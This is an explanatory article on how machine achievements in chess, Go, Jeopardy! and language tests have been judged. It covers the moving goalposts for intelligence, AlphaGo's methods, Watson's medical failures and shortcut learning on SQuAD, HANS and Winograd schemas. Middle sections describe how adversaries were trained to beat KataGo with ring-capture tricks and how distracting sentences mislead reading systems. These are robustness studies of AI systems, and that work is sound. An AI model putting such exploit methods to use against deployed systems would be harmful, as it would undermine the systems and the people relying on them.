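The misquotation is about what gets called AI, and it fits Korf's complaint that successful branches of AI leave the field and take new names. Packt's *Always One Step Ahead* gives the example of A* search, a way of finding a short path that many video games use. It was a new AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary algorithm. A technique can lose the AI label in this way without anyone changing their view of intelligence.

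Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. By that definition, no machine could ever be intelligent. Hofstadter cited the saying in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979.

In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, McCorduck (1979) wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking" (reprinted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect*, 2016). She thought that whether computers think depends on the definition. They don't if thinking can happen only inside a human skull, but they do if it means making difficult judgments, choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice.

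Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that, after Deep Blue, nearly all commentators concluded that chess did not require intelligence, because a simple search algorithm and a massive database had been enough to win. They called this an example of the "ever-moving goalpost", and listed arithmetic, memory and theorem proving as other abilities that people stopped treating as signs of intelligence once machines did better than humans.

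Yet Schaul and colleagues agreed with the commentators about what the victory was worth. Researchers had once argued that serious progress on chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, and Schaul and colleagues answered, "well, no". Someone can consistently think both that people dismissed Deep Blue too easily and that chess had been a poor test.

### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that any success on a narrow task is progress along a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early and persistent critic of AI, credits the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

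Bar-Hillel had seen this error in machine translation. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he recalled that researchers solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Counting solved problems made the work look nearly finished. Over the following decade, five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, and the main result was a better understanding of how complex language is.

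Dreyfus found the same assumption in an early AI anthology, whose editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his brother Stuart's version, in which the climber is a monkey, and gives later examples of the fallacy. People called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-show machine Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and admirers of the language model GPT-3 called it a step toward general intelligence.

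Mitchell also collected forecasts that early successes had encouraged. Shannon, who had been careful about chess in 1950, said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

The story of climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that trees don't reach the moon. In 1965 nobody had comparable knowledge about AI. It is a fallacy to treat a success as proof of a path to general intelligence, but pointing out the fallacy doesn't prove that there is no path. That depends on whether the method behind the success can be extended. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, so they were hardly a step toward anything broader.

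GPT-3's method, unlike Deep Blue's, extended to many more tasks. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how modern language models share the same core components, and report that GPT-4 did well on college admission tests and on many kinds of problems from human intelligence tests. Whatever those scores show about intelligence, people who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence had a better case than those who said the same of Deep Blue.

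### How the same victory can come to mean less

Pothos and Widdows consider the accusation that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine passes the current test, to keep feeling superior. They answer that new tests may instead reflect a better understanding of intelligence. A small calculation shows how a reasonable person could come to think less of a test without changing what they mean by intelligence.

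Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain machine is generally intelligent. They assume that a general system would surely beat the chess champion, and that a narrow system would do so only 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 such machines, 100 would be general and 900 narrow. All 100 general machines would win, and so would 9 of the narrow ones. The probability that a winner is general is therefore

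100/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.92.

The victory raises their belief from 10% to about 92%. Now suppose they learn that search allows a narrow system to win 99% of the time. Of the 900 narrow machines, 891 would win, and the probability becomes

100/(100 + 891) ≈ 0.10.

Once the person corrects their estimate of how often a machine could win without intelligence, the same victory barely changes their belief about whether the machine is intelligent. Their standard for intelligence stays the same. They can therefore avoid the choice Shannon offered in 1950, between admitting that machines think and narrowing the concept of thinking.

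Someone who raises the bar only because a machine has won is assuming that the winner was narrow, which is the point in question. With Deep Blue, there was other evidence of narrowness. Its designers had explained how it worked, and it did nothing but play chess. Some people, including the forecaster in Dr. Dobb's, had also discounted chess as a test of intelligence years before a machine passed it.

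The assumption that a general system would surely win is too strong, since most people have general intelligence and would lose to Kasparov. If a general machine would win only half the time, the 92% falls to 85% and the 10% to 5%. In the second case, winning is mild evidence against general intelligence, because specialists win more often than general machines.

### Moravec's paradox

People had started with something like the 1% estimate because chess is hard for them. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec warned that how hard a task is for people is a bad guide to how hard it is for computers, an idea now known as Moravec's paradox. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

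His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement are very old and highly developed, and they work without our noticing. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of them. We judge how hard a task is by the effort we notice, so we overrate chess and underrate walking across a crowded room. Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders, said that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

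Experts made the same misjudgment. Simon thought that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognize your mother. As late as 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thought he vastly underestimated what happens in that second. She also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus. When Go was described as one of the most challenging domains, he pointed to charades, which people find easy even though it requires them to act, use language and guess what others are thinking.

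Moravec's observation compares selected tasks and is not a law. It leaves out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and tasks that were hard for both, such as proving an important new theorem. The list of tasks that are hard for machines also changes. In 2021 Mitchell still counted conversation among the hardest, but in 2025 Pothos and Widdows judged that most chatbots used language about as well as people do, though how much they understood was unclear. The observation is still useful as a warning that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a machine needs in order to do it. That was a reason to doubt chess as a test of intelligence, whether or not Deep Blue won.

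### Telling a correction from an evasion

A fair critic raises the bar for a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's success, names the new test before a machine passes it, and holds people to the same standard.

The objection that Deep Blue could only play chess doesn't depend on the machine's victory, because it would have been just as true if the machine had lost. Pothos and Widdows think this limitation, more than Deep Blue's brute force, is the main reason people are reluctant to call it intelligent, and they cite the AI researcher François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. The objection that a machine is only computing is much weaker, because it applies to every possible program and so can't distinguish a good performance from a bad one.

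Naming the next test in advance commits the critic to something. Schaul and colleagues did this by building on a formal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the system under test, μ is an environment it can act in, and V is the total reward it can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues therefore proposed testing systems on a random sample of games, written in a special description language, with a limit on computing time.

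A machine built only for chess would do badly on such a test, since chess would be at most one of many games. The paper concedes that if the language could describe only a narrow range of games, the test would mostly measure the skills those games need. But a critic who accepted the test in 2011 would need a new reason to dismiss a machine that passed it.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, argued in a reply to Dreyfus that critics should judge people in the same way as machines. Dreyfus had imagined a machine that bets on horses. A horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just quarreled with the owner. The machine could not check every such possibility, and if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered that the same is true of any human gambler who isn't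 superhumanly well informed.

Applying the same standard to a person and a machine can still lead to different conclusions. No person can examine 100 million positions a second, so people cannot win at chess by Deep Blue's method. In terms of the calculation above, the chance of winning without general abilities is far lower for a person than for a machine. A human champion's victory is therefore better evidence of those abilities than Deep Blue's was.

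### What Dreyfus said about chess

Critics of AI have made bad forecasts too. McDermott admitted telling his students in 1996, after Kasparov won the first match, that computers would need many years to challenge the best players, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus recounted how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and stated that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Soon afterward Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, and he lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that statement as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

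Dreyfus's sentence was indeed about the present, although it fits poorly with his report, a few pages earlier, that Alex Bernstein's program had played two "passable amateur games". He also thought good machine chess was possible in principle, writing that a computer could in theory calculate the whole game.

But Dreyfus also made claims about the future in the paper. He put chess in a class of activities that digital computers could master "to only a small extent", and said that computers were close to the limit of what they could do. In his view, a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, for example by noticing an undefended rook, without going through the pieces one by one. The player then counts out moves and replies. Dreyfus argued that a computer could only count, and that the number of possibilities grew too fast for counting to be enough.

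Dreyfus had ruled out significant developments without saying what would count as significant. Papert asked whether Mac Hack, a chess program, was one. If it was, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary of what machines could do had failed. If it wasn't, because it was not a champion, then Dreyfus did not disagree with researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, and joked that Dreyfus's theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had treated checkers as within a computer's reach and chess as mostly beyond it. Papert took 7 legal moves as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. At those rates, without pruning, a computer that can search 6 ply in chess could search between 10 and 11 ply in checkers with the same amount of work. That is a large difference, but a faster machine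 can make up for it.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) repeated that the boundary was near. He noted that adding more chess knowledge to the routines that picked plausible moves was leading to an unmanageable mass of special cases, and concluded that programs needed something like a master's way of seeing the board. He was right about the trouble with selective programs, but the next year Slate and Atkin solved it by examining every move, and Deep Blue later beat the champion without seeing the board as a master does. Dreyfus had even noted evidence for this approach in a footnote to his 1965 paper, which observes that programs without rules of thumb had done as well as programs with them, or better, wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess.

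He did better than most critics at naming tests in advance. The same paper lists tasks that he thought no digital computer could do, including solving riddles, translating natural language by understanding words in context, and recognizing varied and distorted patterns. Digital computers now translate well and recognize distorted patterns, so he was wrong about those tasks. His criticism is more accurate about the methods of his time, which relied on handwritten rules. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers.

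## Go and Jeopardy!: contests won by systems that learn from data

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo was built around neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training changes gradually until the outputs fit the data. Deep Blue's designers had supplied its chess knowledge by hand, but AlphaGo learned most of what it knew about Go from examples and practice. People therefore had more reason to think that AlphaGo understood Go than that Deep Blue understood chess, and researchers later found a way to test whether AlphaGo-style programs did.

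### Why the chess method failed at Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a typical game of Go at 150 moves with about 250 choices each, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. Chess also has far too many possible games to search, so the 250 choices per move matter more, because they limit how far ahead a full-width search can look. By Marsland's formula, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search of 12 ply would have to score 2 × 250^6 − 1, or about 490 trillion, positions. Deep Blue reached that depth in three minutes of chess, but at the same speed it would have needed 45 days in Go.

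Scoring positions was also a problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a fair first estimate of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are worth the same, but a stone's usefulness depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones across the board.

From the 2000s, programmers got around the difficulty of scoring a Go position by having their programs play many quick games from it to the end and count the wins. The programs spent more of these simulations on the moves that did well. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Pachi, an open-source program that used it, rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

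### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two networks, one to propose moves and one to score positions. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A network learned to predict the moves of strong players from about 30 million examples.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. Without any search, it then won 85% of its games against Pachi. The best earlier network, which had learned only by imitation, had won 11%.
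3. **Scoring.** The improved network played another 30 million games against itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each game.

The designers used only one position per game because neighboring positions are almost identical and share the same result. When they trained on whole games, the network memorized results instead of learning to judge new positions, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*.

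During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability that the imitation network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the search has tried one move with P = 0.4 nine times and has not tried another with P = 0.1. Their bonuses are in the ratio 0.04 to 0.1, so the search tries the second move next unless the first has a clearly higher Q.

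When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the scoring network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network was better at proposing moves than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

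AlphaGo was selective in the way Shannon had wanted a type B program to be. In a match against the European champion in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. The selective chess programs of the 1960s had failed because their handwritten rules discarded good moves. AlphaGo's network rated moves more accurately than those rules, and the search could still return to a move the network had rated low.

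### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, and almost all of them said no human would play it. The imitation network had estimated the chance of a person choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

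AlphaGo cannot have copied the move from its human examples, because the network trained on them rated it so unlikely. The search and the scoring network outweighed that rating, which is good evidence that AlphaGo had learned something about Go that was not in those examples. Whether this counts as creativity depends partly on how the word is defined. One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches its components to students, basically agrees.

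Fortune (2016) reported that Lee won the fourth game after losing the first three. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during play that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79, but that its estimate of its chance of winning did not fall until about move 87.

### Three games from the rules alone

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version of AlphaGo without human examples. Lyre (2019) reports in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that this version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

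*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how training through self-play works. A search guided by the network finds better moves than the network proposes alone. Training adjusts the network to propose the moves the search selected and to predict who won. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. Because the opponent is always a copy of the learner, it is never much stronger or weaker.

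AlphaZero applied this method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program, given only the rules, started from random play and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined 70 million.

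The 24 hours give a misleading idea of how quickly AlphaZero learned. DeepMind used thousands of specialized processors, and the program played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

A program that understands Go should handle unusual positions as well as common ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

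Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have had little to learn from if it lost every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and brought in stronger ones as it began to win.

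The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Two passes in a row end the game, and the computer scoring rules then gave the adversary the win, although human players would have agreed that KataGo was ahead. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness. The researchers added a rule against early passing and repeated the training.

The new adversary found a flaw in KataGo's play. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounded the ring, and captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

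Without search, KataGo plays at the level of a top European professional, but it lost all 1,048 games against the adversary. With 4,096 simulations per move, it is much stronger than any person, but it still lost 97% of the time. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

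The adversary was otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because they give each player a single number.

Another of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The trick also worked against several other leading programs.

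### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defense and two others.

The researchers also tried two other defenses. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. The second was a Go program built with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network combines information mainly from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that it therefore learned a local test of whether a group was safe, which failed on large rings.

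| Defense | Simulations per move by the defended program | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some form of ring. They varied its size or the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a human player. Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its errors.

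The defenses did make attacks harder. An adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Stopping any one known attack also took little compute, so the researchers think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

### Does a blind spot matter?

People have blind spots too. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move in 2006, and nobody concluded that he did not understand chess. The comparison also puts KataGo at one disadvantage, because no professional stays unchanged while an opponent plays them for months in search of a weakness. Go players had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness.

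Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but the conditions of the match support the case for KataGo's strength. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits Shin's win to avoiding fights and playing for territory. But he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points by the estimate in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

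Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up part of the handicap in both. The points it regained may slightly exaggerate its superiority, because a player who is ahead can give up points to keep the game simple. Even so, the best human player lost a game with this head start, while Pelrine had won without one.

The defense is less convincing as an argument that KataGo understands what makes a group safe. A person who has lost one ring-shaped group can see why and watch for others of any size. KataGo trained on many examples and still misjudged slightly different ones, although the rule for capturing is the same for every shape. It seems to have learned to judge groups in a way that works for the shapes common in its own games. More search partly corrects the network's error, but at 65,536 simulations the program still made mistakes that an amateur would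 avoid.

### Watson

After Deep Blue, IBM turned to a contest in language, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Its clues can be indirect or contain puns, and a wrong answer costs money, so contestants must judge how sure they are before they press the buzzer. In a match recorded in January 2011, IBM's Watson won $77,147 against the show's two most successful champions, Ken Jennings, who won $24,000, and Brad Rutter, who won $21,600.

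Watson produced possible answers, gathered and analyzed evidence for them, and computed its confidence, in the outline by Boloker (2011), in *Building Watson*. A clue in Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, shows the steps. It asks who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974:

1. Watson analyzed the clue to find what kind of answer it wanted, in this case a person.
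2. It searched its stored texts and collected many candidates, including Nixon.
3. It searched again with each candidate added to the clue and found passages such as one stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date.
4. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. One might count shared words, while another checked whether the grammar made Nixon the person pardoned and not the one who granted the pardon.
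5. Watson combined the scores into a confidence for each candidate, using weights learned from old clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer if the best candidate's confidence was high enough.

Watson's most famous mistake was to answer "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Its confidence was low, and it would not have answered an ordinary clue, but contestants must answer in the final round. Watson's confidence was a better guide to its errors than that of KataGo, whose network predicted almost certain victory in games it was about to lose.

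Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, wrote that a computer had outperformed human experts at answering a broad range of questions. But the score also reflects buzzer speed, because all three contestants often know an answer and the fastest on the buzzer gets the money. Watson received each clue as text and pressed the buzzer mechanically, with very consistent timing.

IBM wanted more than a quiz champion from the start. NSF's *Building Watson*, the announcement of a lecture by Ferrucci, calls the contest a "proof-point" for computers that answer questions across a broad domain of human knowledge. In 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues had already listed health care, regulatory compliance and customer support among the possible uses. This hope was more reasonable than the one about chess, because the quiz covered many subjects and IBM's team had designed little of the method for any one of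 them.

IBM soon applied Watson to cancer care, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before using it to treat patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained another product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that this product had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations and that its training had relied on a small number of invented patients. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

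*Jeopardy!* suited Watson's method in ways that medicine did not. A clue has one short answer, which usually appears in many texts, and the show's archive supplied thousands of solved examples for setting the weights. A cancer patient may have several defensible treatments, and experts may disagree about which is best. Much of the relevant information is in doctors' notes about that patient rather than in reference books.

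### The trained player and the training method

A general training method can produce a narrow player. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that AlphaZero's networks for chess and shogi cannot play Go well. Each network is as narrow as Deep Blue in this respect. But to make Deep Blue play shogi, its designers would have had to replace its chips and much of its chess knowledge, while DeepMind only had to supply the rules and train a new network.

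Lyre calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable" for this reason, although he thinks it is still far from general intelligence because people have to specify its goal. Dean lists later uses of the method outside board games. MuZero, a successor that works without being told the rules, learned to play Atari video games. Its approach also improved a part of YouTube's video compression by about 4%, and memory allocation on chips by about as much. More specialized descendants found faster sorting routines and solved problems from mathematical olympiads.

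AlphaTensor, another of these descendants, shows that such a transfer requires designers to turn the new problem into a game. Its designers wanted faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. In their one-player game, each move adds one multiplication to a procedure, and the goal is to complete a correct procedure in as few moves as possible. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a procedure that uses 47 multiplications, while the best previously known method used 49.

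A shared name is poor evidence that a method has carried over. Lyre counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as part of the same series, but Dean sees no sign that its ideas came from AlphaGo. The documented successes came where people could define the possible moves and a computer could quickly score millions of attempts. Cancer care does not allow this, because a treatment's result may take years to appear and nobody can restart the same patient's treatment from the beginning.

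## Reading, common-sense and conversation tests passed by unintended routes

Staging a contest like *Jeopardy!* is expensive, so researchers mostly compare language systems on written tests that a computer can grade. These tests need short questions with fixed answers. A system may answer correctly by using a shortcut, a regularity in the test that reveals the answers, without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The questions may also have appeared in its training data. A conversation with a human judge has no fixed answers, but its result depends on how the judge expects a machine to talk.

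### Reading: the SQuAD announcements

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their programs had beaten people at SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University. Alibaba's program scored 82.44 out of 100 and Microsoft's about 82.6, while people had scored 82.304. Alibaba's lead was about one question in 700. *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* (Lee, 2018) began, "First, they beat us at chess. Then it was Go." Bloomberg's headline was *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

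SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to decide where that run begins and ends. The test's creator told the fact-checkers at Full Fact (2018) that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". The skill was still useful. Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reported in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* that the company had used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers during its annual shopping festival.

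Six months before the announcements, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown that a system could do well on SQuAD without reading closely. According to one paragraph, the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked who had been 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

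They produced most of these distracting sentences by a fixed procedure:

1. Change some words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a false answer of the same grammatical type, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
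4. Have people correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

Jia and Liang tried this on 16 systems and graded them by F1, a score that gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The average fell from 75 to 36. This test was somewhat harsh because it used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the systems still averaged about 47, while the human score fell from 92.6 to 89.2. The systems had apparently learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question. This usually works on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs because they seldom contain a second sentence that fits the question almost as well.

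Jia and Liang's results show that systems could score well on SQuAD without being able to tell an answer from a sentence with similar words, so a high score was weak evidence of reading. They tested systems from 2017, so their results don't show how the two programs that made the news would have coped. In 2018 Stanford researchers released a harder version of SQuAD, with over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. Systems passed the human score on that version in 2019.

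### Inference: right answers from a wrong rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed in advance which shortcut a system would learn and built a test on which it would fail. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, got 84% on the standard test. McCoy and his co-authors suspected that it accepted any conclusion whose words all appeared in the first sentence. Two pairs show the difference:

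- "The judge was paid by the actor." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? Yes.
- "The actor was paid by the judge." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge? No.

The suspected rule gives "yes" both times. The standard training set encouraged BERT to learn this rule, which gave the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the 261 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a system could handle them by learning a second crude rule.

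The new test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one limited to runs of consecutive words and the other to complete clauses or phrases. Random guessing would score about 50% on every part of the test.

| What the rule accepts | Example where it fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
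|---|---|---|---|
| Any words from the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor, so the doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| A run of consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced, so the actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran, so the artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Scores so far below 50% are more informative than scores near it, because a confused system would guess and get about half right. BERT gave the wrong answer consistently, as a system following the rule would. The sentences are odd. Trained linguists got 97% of them right and online workers only 76%, but the workers did about equally well on both halves.

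McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than BERT's design, since other tests had shown that BERT could tell a subject from an object. They added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%, and BERT's score rose to almost 100% in every category. To check whether BERT had merely memorized the templates, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out of the added examples. BERT handled several of the missing types well. But when all the added passive examples had false conclusions, it scored 0% on passives with true conclusions. It had probably learned another shortcut, which was to reject every passive.

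Ordinary training still produces the original problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored between 1% and 10% on the three groups of pairs where the rule fails. The best correction the paper lists for BERT raised its overall HANS score from 52% to 65%. BERT is eight years old and far smaller than current language models, so these figures are evidence about a way of training, not about the models people use today.

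Image recognition had the same problem. For years researchers measured it on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that often show a single object in a typical setting. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed household objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the new set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of them shared with ImageNet, and that leading models did about 40–45% worse on it. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) attributes part of this drop to giving the models whole cluttered scenes instead of the object alone. Training also made a large difference. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored 72% on ObjectNet, while an older model with the same ImageNet score got 33%.

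### Common sense: the Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, tried to design a test that no shortcut could pass. His best-known example is a sentence with two possible endings:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [large/small].

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but changing the last word to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Hector Levesque reasoned that a reader must know something about objects and containers to choose correctly. He called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, and in 2010 proposed a set of them as a replacement for the Turing test.

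*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes Levesque's precautions against unintended solutions. He ruled out sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a race car that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "race car" and "fast" often occur together. The test used only one version of each sentence pair, chosen at random. A system that always picked the nearest noun would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it would average exactly 50%. HANS used a similar method to expose BERT's shortcuts, but Levesque built his into the test from the beginning.

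For several years the test looked as hard as he had hoped. People score about 95%, but at the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions taken mostly from books. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original schemas scored 57.1% in 2018. The best score rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

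The successful systems were language models that had also been trained on pronoun questions. Such a model estimates how likely a word is in its context. Without having been given any facts about containers, it can replace the pronoun with "the trophy" and then "the suitcase" and choose whichever makes the sentence more probable.

Simple word association explains only a little of this success. In one set of 273 sentences, researchers found 37 that broke Levesque's rule. For example, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score

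(37 + 118)/273 ≈ 57%.

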